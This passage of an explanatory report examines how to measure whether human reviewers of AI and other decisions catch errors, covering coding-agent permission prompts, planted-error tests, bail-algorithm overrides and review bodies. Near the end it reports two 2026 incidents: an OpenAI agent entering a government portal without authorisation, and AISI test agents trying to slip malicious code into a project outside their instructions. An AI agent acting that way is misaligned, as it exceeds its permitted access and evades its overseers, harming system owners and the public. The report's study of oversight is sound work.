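An organisation with many AI or human reviewers could use the method. If it assigned cases at random, it would have an advantage over the IRS. Without random assignment, skilled reviewers may get the most suspicious cases, and their high find rates will partly reflect which cases they were given. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring*, a later study of nuclear safety, raises a similar concern about regulators who watch a plant more closely when they think it is less safe. Each reviewer also needs enough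 cases. Feinstein (2004), in *Statistical Analysis of Compliance Using the NRP Data*, doubted that a proposed sample of about 1,100 taxpayers would contain enough cases per examiner. AI outputs with a 2% error rate would require far larger caseloads, because a reviewer who sees 15 of them will usually see no errors.

Feinstein suggested fixing the absolute level by finding a few outstanding examiners and giving them a set of reference cases. This would make the estimate much more credible, but it requires the trusted second check that the method was meant to avoid.

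### A sudden increase in scrutiny

Sometimes an outside event makes people look much harder at some organisations than at others. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest American audit firms until the collapse of its client Enron, an energy company, in late 2001. Andersen's other clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors who bet on falling share prices, and the new auditors all had reason to search these companies for the next scandal.

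Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this to estimate how much misconduct normally stays hidden. They counted cases that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, and compared former Andersen clients with other large companies:

detection rate in normal times = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

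This holds if Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to commit fraud and if the extra scrutiny exposed all their fraud.

| Kind of case | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrections of published accounts | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits of all kinds | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
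| Enforcement releases by the markets regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

(The counts in each group follow from the published totals and detection rates.)

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the first two rows, because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. The first row's rate is sensitive to small changes in the data, since two fewer cases among Andersen's clients would have raised it to 41%. Most of the evidence therefore comes from corrections of accounts, which Dyck and colleagues say are not a measure of fraud. They excluded simple clerical errors, but a correction does not prove that anyone meant to deceive. The lawsuits also ended in settlements, so all of the fraud in the study is alleged.

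The 33% estimate rests on the assumption that scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's clients, which is surely false. If the searchers missed some, the normal detection rate is lower than 33%. It is also lower if Enron's collapse made people look harder at other companies, because the comparison group was then under more scrutiny than usual.

The other assumption, that Andersen's clients were typical companies, is more contentious because the auditor was disgraced. If its clients had committed fraud 50% more often than other companies, the detection rate would be 50%, not 33%. Dyck and colleagues reply that a court overturned Andersen's conviction for obstructing justice, and that its clients had no more known misconduct than other companies in 1998–2000. But a lax auditor might have more dishonest clients and catch fewer of them, so similar rates of known misconduct don't show that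 the clients were equally honest. Better evidence comes from two scores that estimate the likelihood of manipulation from a company's accounts, whether or not anyone caught it. Andersen's clients did not score significantly worse on either. Their known misconduct also did not differ significantly from that of other companies in 2004–2006, after the special attention had faded, although the comparison is imprecise for lawsuits.

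Nervous new auditors may also have demanded corrections that a calmer auditor would have thought unnecessary. If a quarter of the corrections at Andersen's clients were of this kind, the detection rate for corrections would be 45%, not 34%.

The headline estimates also vary with the definition and the data. A 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales) estimated that a quarter of frauds are detected and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. The published version estimates that 10% are doing so in an average year. That figure uses the 33% detection rate, and the 47% rate from the lawsuits would give about 7%. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020) used a statistical model trained on enforcement cases and estimated that 22.3% of listed companies misrepresent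 their finances. It is reasonable to conclude that most misconduct of this kind goes undetected, but the estimates vary too much to conclude that exactly two-thirds does.

A government agency that uses the same AI tool in many offices could make a similar comparison if a scandal brought investigators to some of them. It should count only errors from before the investigators arrived, because staff will behave differently afterwards. The scandal should also be unrelated to how bad those offices were, which is rarely the case. If the agency can choose which offices to examine more closely, it should choose them at random.

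### Complaints, appeals and incident reports

People outside the review process find errors too. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators played a large part in exposing them, and detection did not rely on auditors, investors or the markets regulator. Financial rewards and access to information made people more likely to come forward. A person affected by an AI's decision often knows things the reviewer doesn't, such as whether the income on file is correct, so complaints can reveal errors that the file doesn't show.

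It is tempting to read the share of appeals that succeed as a measure of how often the original decisions were wrong. In the running example, the reviewer passed 9,880 decisions and 140 of them were wrong, an escape rate of 1.4%. Suppose the appeal body always gets the answer right:

| | Appealing is easy | Appealing is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions appealed | 70 of 140 | 14 of 140 |
| Right decisions appealed | 1,330 of 9,740 | 14 of 9,740 |
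| Appeals that succeed | 5% | 50% |
| Escape rate | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The reversal rate differs tenfold although the decisions are equally good. It depends on who appeals:

reversed ÷ upheld = (wrong ÷ right among passed decisions) × (appeal rate for wrong decisions ÷ appeal rate for right ones)

A high reversal rate may mean only that people with weak cases don't appeal, while a low one may mean that appealing is free or that the appeal body defers to the original decision. A falling rate could reflect better decisions or a new form that discourages people who would have won from appealing.

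Successful appeals set an upper limit on the detection rate. If the reviewer caught 60 errors and appeals exposed another 70, the reviewer caught at most 60 of 130, or 46%. With only 14 successful appeals, the limit rises to 81%, even though the true rate is 30% in both cases. An organisation that makes it hard to appeal will therefore look better by this measure.

Some errors rarely lead to a complaint or appeal. People seldom appeal against a mistake in their favour, and a job applicant may never learn that software rejected them. A shortage of complaints can therefore be weak evidence that errors are rare. Under New York City's hiring law, the Comptroller's staff found far more potential problems than there were complaints.

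Appeals also can't serve as the second list, alongside the reviewer's corrections, in a capture–recapture estimate of the reviewer's errors. Nobody needs to appeal against a decision the reviewer has corrected, so the two lists have almost nothing in common. An evaluator can instead compare two sources that both cover the decisions the reviewer passed. If appeals expose 35 misses, incident reports from staff expose 20, and 5 are on both lists, the estimate is 35 × 20 ÷ 5 = 140 misses. This estimate is very sensitive to the size of the overlap, since an overlap of 3 would give 233 and an overlap of 8 would give 88. The sources are also not independent. A serious error is more likely to produce both an appeal and a report, which makes the estimate too low, while a staff member who sees that an appeal is under way may not bother to file a report, which makes it too high.

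Appeals are more useful when an organisation knows what share of wrong decisions lead to a successful appeal. An organisation that has re-examined a random sample of one year's approvals can check how many of the errors it found had already been successfully appealed. If a quarter had, 35 successful appeals in a later year would suggest about 140 misses. The organisation would have to measure the share again whenever it changed the appeal deadline, the form or the letter telling people they can appeal.

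## Signs of rubber-stamping, and how to read them

Planted errors and second checks cost money, so critics and managers often judge reviewers from existing records, especially the approval rate. But that rate depends on the quality of the cases as well as on the reviewer. A court that grants 98% of police requests looks like a rubber stamp even if nearly all of those requests deserved approval.

### What an approval rate can show

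In the running example, 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. Four very different reviewers would have these approval rates:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 98% |
| Rejects one output in 50 at random | 4 | 196 | 98% |
| Never reads, approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| The reviewer in the running example | 60 | 60 | 98.8% |

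If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error and makes no false rejections approves 98% of outputs, and so does one who rejects 2% at random. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it has an approval rate only two percentage points higher. If 0.5% of outputs were wrong, that gap would shrink to half a point.

The rate becomes more useful when someone has a separate estimate of the base error rate. Nobody can catch more errors than the number of outputs they reject, so:

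detection rate ≤ override rate ÷ base error rate

The reviewer in the running example could have caught at most 60% of the errors (1.2 ÷ 2), and actually caught 30%, because half of the rejections were false flags. A reviewer who approved 99.9% of the same outputs could have caught at most 5%. A high approval rate is therefore strong evidence of rubber-stamping only if there is also evidence that many of the cases were bad.

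### Utah's search warrants

American police usually need a judge's permission to search a home. An officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause to believe the home contains evidence of a crime. Utah's online system records, to the second, when the officer submits the affidavit, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides.

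*Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) combined these times with the text of approved applications. It covered 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges and magistrates from March 2017 to January 2020. Judges eventually approved 98% of them, and over 93% on the first submission. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

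The average adult reads about 238 words of non-fiction a minute, or roughly 700 in three minutes. After allowing for the length and complexity of the affidavits, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the warrants they approved. The researchers also closely read a small random sample of approved applications and found that some were unconstitutionally vague, some lacked corroboration for their evidence, and some contained important errors that the judge had not caught. These examples show that judges approved bad warrants, but the sample is too small to give a good estimate of how many.

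Judges offered several innocent explanations in interviews. Some kinds of warrant, such as those in drink-driving cases, arguably need less analysis. Affidavits contain repetition and unnecessary language, and a judge who has already sent one back can check the corrected version quickly. The researchers tested each explanation, and the result held. Court officials had made similar points to The Salt Lake Tribune (2018), which found that one judge had approved a search 26 seconds after opening a nine-page affidavit. The officials also said that an officer may request several warrants based on the same facts in one investigation.

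The reading speed is a weaker part of the argument. Judges probably read legal text faster than the average adult, especially text as formulaic as an affidavit, though studies find that comprehension falls as reading speed rises, even for people who are only skimming. The recorded times overstate the length of some reviews, because the clock keeps running if a judge opens an affidavit and then takes a phone call. The haste predates the online system. In 1985, researchers who had observed 84 warrant proceedings reported a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds.

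The data also have gaps. Utah supplied no text for applications that judges refused or officers withdrew, so nobody can compare their quality with that of approved applications. A small percentage of warrants are missing because they are sealed. For refused applications, the researchers had to infer which judge was on duty from shift patterns, which they could not do reliably in two of the state's judicial districts. KSL NewsRadio reports that the Utah Judiciary objected to what it called inaccuracies in the article and problems with its methods. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thinks similar shortcomings are likely in other states. That is plausible, but as far as de Figueiredo and colleagues know, only Utah records when the judge first opens the application.

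The study is strong evidence that many judges did not read the whole affidavit, but weaker evidence that they would have approved anything. The researchers reject that second reading, partly because some officers had to revise an application several times. Judges turned back up to 7% of applications on first submission. If 5% lacked probable cause, judges could have stopped all of them at that stage, but if 20% did, they stopped at most about a third. Nobody knows the true share, so the 93% approval rate can't show whether judges were rubber-stamping.

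### Insurance denials signed in batches

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and another news outlet reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled these reviews. Cigna's PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each illness. Doctors then sign denials in batches for the claims that don't match. PXDX is much simpler than a modern AI system, but the doctors served as in-line reviewers.

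According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor signed 121,000 denials in two months. Even doing nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Former employees said doctors did not see patients' records, and the executive who led the system's development said no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and denies nobody care, because the reviews happen after treatment.

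Cigna's 1.2 seconds are better evidence of rubber-stamping than Utah's three minutes, because even a fast, skilled doctor can't find an error in a file without opening it. But they don't show how many denials were wrong. A list of matching codes might be right about most claims with no doctor involved. It was wrong about one patient, whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer then overturned it. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would reveal little about the other denials.

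Several patients sued Cigna. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using PXDX. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge disagreed, holding that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

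A judge has to take the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling was not a finding about what Cigna did. He dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits themselves, and found that the insurance claims of three of the six patients had not gone through PXDX. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on these patients' claims broke federal benefits law. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026). They proposed March 2027 for finishing their arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the court has scheduled the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

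### Permission requests from coding agents

A coding agent can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, which makes the user an in-line reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its agent approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most requests are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to object. But many of them may have rejected a plan because they preferred a different approach, not because they found an error.

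Better evidence comes from a planted-error test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the commands past "auto mode", an automated check that it was about to make the default. The published totals give this table:

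| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' detection rate was 13.6% (95% interval 12% to 16%), compared with 89% for the automated check. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding their review to the check would have raised detection by less than one percentage point.

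If the testers refused harmless requests as often as ordinary users refuse requests in general, about 3% of the time, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8. That is low but above zero, so they were not purely rubber-stamping. The picture is worse for long sessions. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is barely more than the 3%. (The comparison is rough, because it combines paid testers with real users.)

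The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it supported a change to its product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that people tire of confirming actions and that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, especially about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

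The 97% also excludes every action the agent took without asking permission. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder in February 2026, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but users can interrupt because they noticed a mistake or because they had a new idea, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors.

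Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice assumes people review better when reviews are rare and the stakes are high, an assumption the experiment did not test.

### Approval and the quality of the case

A reviewer who reads the cases should approve weak ones less often than strong ones. To test this, an organisation can plant weak cases, or sort cases by a measure of quality that the reviewer had no part in, such as the results of a second check. Suppose a reviewer approves 192 of 200 strong cases and 180 of 200 weak ones. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11. Pure rubber-stamping would produce no gap, so this reviewer is probably paying some attention, but still approves nine out of ten weak cases.

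The measure of quality has to be hidden from the reviewer. If the screen displays the AI's confidence score, a reviewer can reject everything below 60% without reading the cases, and approval will still fall as quality falls. The test can also make careful reviewers look like they are rubber-stamping. If a filter has already removed the weak cases, the remaining ones may be so similar in quality that even a careful reviewer approves them all at the same rate. A score that measures the wrong thing, such as how well written a document is, has the same effect.

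### Time and length

At 238 words a minute, 2,000 words take about eight minutes to read. Comparing each review with that figure is crude, because people read at different speeds and every case takes some time to open and close. It is better to check how much longer a reviewer spends on long cases than on short ones:

implied reading speed = extra words ÷ extra minutes

If reviews take 3 minutes for 1,000-word files and 3.2 minutes for 4,000-word files, the extra 3,000 words add only 0.2 minutes, which implies a reading speed of 15,000 words a minute. Nobody reads that fast, so the reviewer must be skipping most of the extra text.

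A reviewer may have good reason to skip part of a file. Long files often contain standard paragraphs, or facts the reviewer read an hour earlier in a related case, so the word count should include only text that is new to that reviewer. Some reviewers also print files out or discuss a case before opening it, and the recorded review time excludes that work. For requests from coding agents, a log of whether the user opened the affected files would be more useful than review time, since a dangerous command may be only five words long.

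A very short review time can rule out a full reading, but a long one can't prove that the reviewer read the file, because it can sit open unattended. If managers start to penalise fast reviews, reviewers can wait before clicking. Managers may also press reviewers to work faster. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a former medical director who found wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases in files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day says that her bosses told her to work faster and threatened to fire her. In a workplace like that, short reviews may be due more to speed targets than to the reviewers themselves.

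Like the surveillance court's judges, a judge who reads every word can't detect a lie that the file supports. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home during a raid. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite reports that the judge who approved the warrant had signed five such warrants within 12 minutes. The affidavit contained little or no evidence that the people inside were dangerous enough to justify entering without warning, which a careful reader could have noticed. But investigators later found that the officers had also lied under oath.

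### Differences between reviewers

If two reviewers receive equally good caseloads and one approves 98% while the other approves 80%, their rates of wrong verdicts must add up to at least 18%, so at least one of them is wrong in 9% of cases or more. The gap does not show whether the lenient reviewer is missing errors or the strict one is rejecting sound cases.

Some Utah judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than colleagues in the same district, and some took seven times as long. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large. The judges averaged about 280 applications each. At that caseload, the highest and lowest approval rates among 120 equally strict judges would differ by roughly eight points by chance. The difference could be much larger among judges with only a few dozen applications, so anyone using this test should calculate the expected spread from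 the real caseloads.

Differences in caseload are harder to rule out. A judge on night duty may see more drink-driving cases, and an officer with a weak application may wait for a lenient judge. Random assignment prevents both. Reviewers can also disagree in good faith about a vague standard. American courts, for example, treat probable cause as a matter of judgement that can't be reduced to a neat set of rules.

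Agreement is no proof of care. Two reviewers who approve everything will never disagree.

### Copied reasons

After the first reports of hasty warrants in Utah, some groups proposed that judges should have to explain in writing why they approved each one, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2019). An organisation can compare a reviewer's written reasons across cases and with the AI's explanations. If the reviewer uses the same sentence in 300 cases, or repeats the AI's explanation word for word, the reasons are no evidence that the reviewer thought about the case.

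Standardised written reasons don't show whether a reviewer considered the case. Similar cases deserve similar reasons, and lawyers often recommend standard wording because it has survived earlier appeals. The repetition may also start with the applicant. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study of nearly 250 drug warrants issued in San Diego in 1998, in which officers' grounds for a search tended to be standard text rather than facts about the case, so a judge who summarised them accurately would sound repetitive too.

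Asking an outside reader which of five similar files a set of reasons belongs to is a better test than counting repeated phrases. A reader who is guessing will be right 20% of the time. Reasons that fit any of the five files add nothing to a bare approval. The test fails if the reviewer can ask an AI to write the reasons, because a language model can produce specific, varied explanations for a decision that nobody considered. The organisation can reduce this problem by having reviewers record their reasons before they see the AI's reasons, though reviewers could still use another tool.

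### Changes late in a shift

The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers may be due to fatigue or habit, or to differences between the testers. Those who click through requests quickly reach 50 sooner than those who read them, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. Comparing each reviewer's early and late decisions removes that problem. Putting cases in random order prevents the approval rate from rising during the day simply because staff deal with urgent or difficult cases first.

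A steady approval rate is not reassuring when errors are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user catches 17% of the dangerous requests at the start of a session but only 5% by the end, while treating harmless requests the same throughout. The approval rate rises by about 0.01 percentage points, which is far too small a change to notice. To detect the decline reliably, an organisation would need to plant roughly 100 errors at each end of the session.

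## Whether a caught error is corrected, and whether overrides help

A reviewer can catch many errors and still leave the final decisions no better. The reviewer in the running example corrects 60 errors but creates 60 new ones. The organisation has paid for 10,000 reviews and still has 200 wrong decisions, though 60 of them now affect different people.

### When review is worth its cost

Review leaves an organisation better off when

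errors corrected × cost of an error > right decisions overturned × cost of overturning one + cost of review

Only corrected errors count here, because a flag that nobody acts on prevents no harm.

Suppose each review takes four and a half minutes and costs $3, or $30,000 in total. If an uncorrected error and a wrongly overturned decision each cost $100, the 60 corrections save as much as the 60 wrongly overturned decisions cost, and the organisation loses the $30,000. If an uncorrected error costs $1,000 and a wrongly overturned decision still costs $100, the corrections save $60,000 and the wrongly overturned decisions cost $6,000. After paying for the reviews, the organisation is $24,000 better off. It would break even if each review cost $5.40, which pays for about eight minutes of the reviewer's time.

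| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Net result if an error costs $100 | Net result if an error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 60 | 60 | −$30,000 | +$24,000 |
| Same skill, lower threshold for objecting | 120 | 410 | −$59,000 | +$49,000 |
| Running example, but the organisation acts on only half of the objections | 30 | 30 | −$30,000 | −$3,000 |

Objecting more readily roughly doubles the loss when the two mistakes are equally bad, and roughly doubles the gain when a miss is ten times as bad. In the last row, ignoring half of the objections turns a gain into a loss, because the reviews take just as much work as before.

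A simpler test leaves out the cost of review and uses the accuracy of overrides, meaning the share of them that were right. For yes-or-no decisions, overrides improve the outcome when

accuracy of overrides > cost of a false flag ÷ (cost of a false flag + cost of an error)

If missing an AI error and overriding a correct output are equally harmful, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. If missing an error is ten times as harmful, overrides break even when 1 in 11 is right. The reviewer in the running example is right in 50% of overrides. That is 25 times the 2% expected from overriding at random, but it brings no net benefit if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

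### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime, and recommends release or detention. The judge can overrule the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm's recommendations. It used records from one American city starting in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

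When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Scoring these overrides is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If researchers counted only misconduct by released defendants, a judge who jailed nearly everyone would look excellent. Angelova and colleagues therefore developed statistical methods for estimating accuracy when some outcomes are missing. Their results depend on those methods and on treating pretrial misconduct as the outcome to predict. A judge who releases a defendant with small children may knowingly accept more risk for the family's sake, and would score badly for it.

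*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, reports that judges who did worse than the algorithm were significantly more likely than the successful judges to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a poor predictor of misconduct. When the researchers gave a machine-learning model more information about the cases, it became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. This suggests that the successful judges were better at picking out the relevant facts. But the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group had about six people.

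The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County also had information that the algorithm lacked, and they used it to correct faulty scores. The bail study shows that extra information is not enough, because many reviewers give weight to the wrong parts of it. An organisation would lose its best reviewers' contributions if it banned overrides, but it would probably make worse decisions if it encouraged everyone to override more.

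Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three economists, studies judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so their greater willingness to detain people apparently did little for public safety.

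Whether overrides appear to help also depends on the comparison. *Man and machine* summarises a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen in which people given an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people working alone, but significantly worse ones than the algorithm. An organisation that compared its AI-assisted staff only with unassisted staff would conclude that the arrangement worked, and miss that the staff's changes were making the algorithm's output worse.

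### When the AI stops working

The case for letting people override an AI is stronger if the AI might break down. In the 2026 experiment with heart sounds, physicians' overrides lowered accuracy by nine percentage points while the AI was still 90% accurate. At most about a third of their overrides in that block were right, and that assumes they caught every error the AI made. Once the AI was always wrong, every override was right, and the physicians scored 58% where the AI alone would have scored zero.

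If an AI always behaved in one of these two ways, overrides would improve average accuracy only if it was broken more than roughly 13% of the time (9 ÷ 67). Few organisations would keep using a tool that failed so often. However, the calculation assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and that nobody ever switches the AI off. A physician who noticed the breakdown and had the tool withdrawn would prevent all of its later errors, including those other physicians would have missed. For a reliable AI, most of the value of oversight may therefore come from noticing when it stops being reliable, rather than from correcting individual outputs.

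### Review bodies that cannot compel

An in-line reviewer can usually stop a decision, but many external review bodies can only recommend action. New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board, for example, investigates complaints about police officers and recommends discipline. The police commissioner makes the final decision, and commissioners have often imposed lighter penalties than the board recommended, or none at all. State law also generally allows 18 months to bring disciplinary charges, so an officer may go undisciplined because the investigation took too long.

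A rejected recommendation does not prove that the police left an error uncorrected, because the board may have been wrong. The board and the commissioner's department both have an interest in the answer, so somebody independent of both would have to re-examine a random sample of the rejected cases to find out who was right.

In Gujarat, pollution fell after auditors began reporting honestly, but the regulator there could close a plant. A review body that isn't backed by such a power depends on the goodwill of the organisation it reviews.

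Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and Meta must carry out the Board's rulings, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. In one 2026 case, the Board overturned Meta's decision on a reported AI-generated sexualised video. The Board also issues summary decisions for cases in which Meta reversed its own decision after the Board selected them. Meta could recognise these mistakes when it looked again, but it did so only because the Board had selected the posts.

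A binding ruling corrects one post, but Meta makes an enormous number of content decisions. The Board's policy recommendations could prevent many more errors, but Meta is free to reject them. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response can be a refusal. According to the blog post *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), the Board's own five-year report says that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations, which leaves at least 75 not implemented.

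Seventy-five per cent is a high share for a body that cannot enforce its recommendations, but it's hard to tell from that figure how much good the recommendations did. A company can accept many that are easy to carry out and refuse the few that would lose it money or users. The share also depends on how recommendations are counted. In an appendix to its report, Meta says that the Board made similar recommendations in three separate cases and that it tracks its work on all three under one of them. If a company carried out 6 of 10 recommendations, and 3 of the 4 it refused were versions of the same one, its share would be 60% if those three were counted separately and 75% if they were counted as one.

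Evidence about results is more useful than a count. Turner reports that Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed content after a government complained that the content broke local law, as the Board had advised. Over one year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and they are now close to 100% for content restricted under local law. Meta measured this itself, but the link between the recommendation and the result is fairly direct. The Board's report gives another example, in which Instagram posts containing an Iranian protest slogan increased by 29% after a Board decision. The link there is weaker because events in Iran could also have changed how many people posted the slogan.

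The Board also depends on Meta for information. When it reviewed Meta's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it sent the company 46 questions. Meta fully answered 37 (80%), answered two in part and declined to answer seven. The Board could publish Meta's refusal but had no way to get the answers.

Timing also limits the Board's influence. In April 2025 the Board rebuked Meta over an overhaul of its content policies that was already under way. Among other changes, Meta had replaced its fact-checking partnerships with Community Notes, a tool similar to one on X. Meta promised to respond within 60 days, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Later that year the Board agreed to advise on extending Community Notes to other countries. This time its advice could come before the decision, when changing course is easier.

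### Two incidents in 2026

An error can do harm before someone corrects it. The unusually detailed timelines of two 2026 incidents involving AI agents show where the delays occurred.

In the first, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into an Australian government web portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation. It retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

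| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the agency confirmed the weakness in the portal | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| Total | 19 June to 15 September | 88 |

(OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August at the latest, so the first stage may have been shorter and the second longer. An Associated Press report on ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but OpenAI also places it in June.)

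OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Those delays were a small part of the total. If OpenAI had written on the day it recorded the breach, it would have saved at least 29 days, compared with a day and a half if the agency had opened the email at once.

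OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, and Australian ministers described the data as not particularly sensitive. The delay was still risky, because the agency could not fix the portal's weakness until it knew about it, and anyone else who found the weakness in the meantime could have used it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government, and he ordered an inquiry that will also examine why Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach.

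In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. On 16 September it had published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned model behaviour. Any disclosure deadline depends on its starting point, and one counted from when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach would have left out the first 54 days.

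The second incident is the UK AI Security Institute's July test, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the unauthorised behaviour to 25–28 July. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the agents had already been acting outside their instructions for up to three days. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring detected the activity only after it had happened, and that monitoring designed for the test could have caught it sooner. It is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

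The project's maintainer, the volunteer or employee who decides which changes go into the software, refused the code before it could do any damage, so no later correction was necessary. The maintainer had an advantage over the Australian agency because proposed code stays out of a project until somebody accepts it, whether the maintainer is suspicious, busy or away. The Medicare agent needed nobody's approval, so the weakness stayed open until several people had acted.

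One catch in one attempt is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 21% to 100%, by the Wilson interval, so this result does not show that human maintainers reliably stop malicious code. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The maintainer had no part in the test, and AISI had not planned to rely on outsiders as a safeguard.

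### Measuring correction

Three measures cover what happens after a reviewer finds an error. The first is

share acted on = findings the organisation acted on in time ÷ all findings issued

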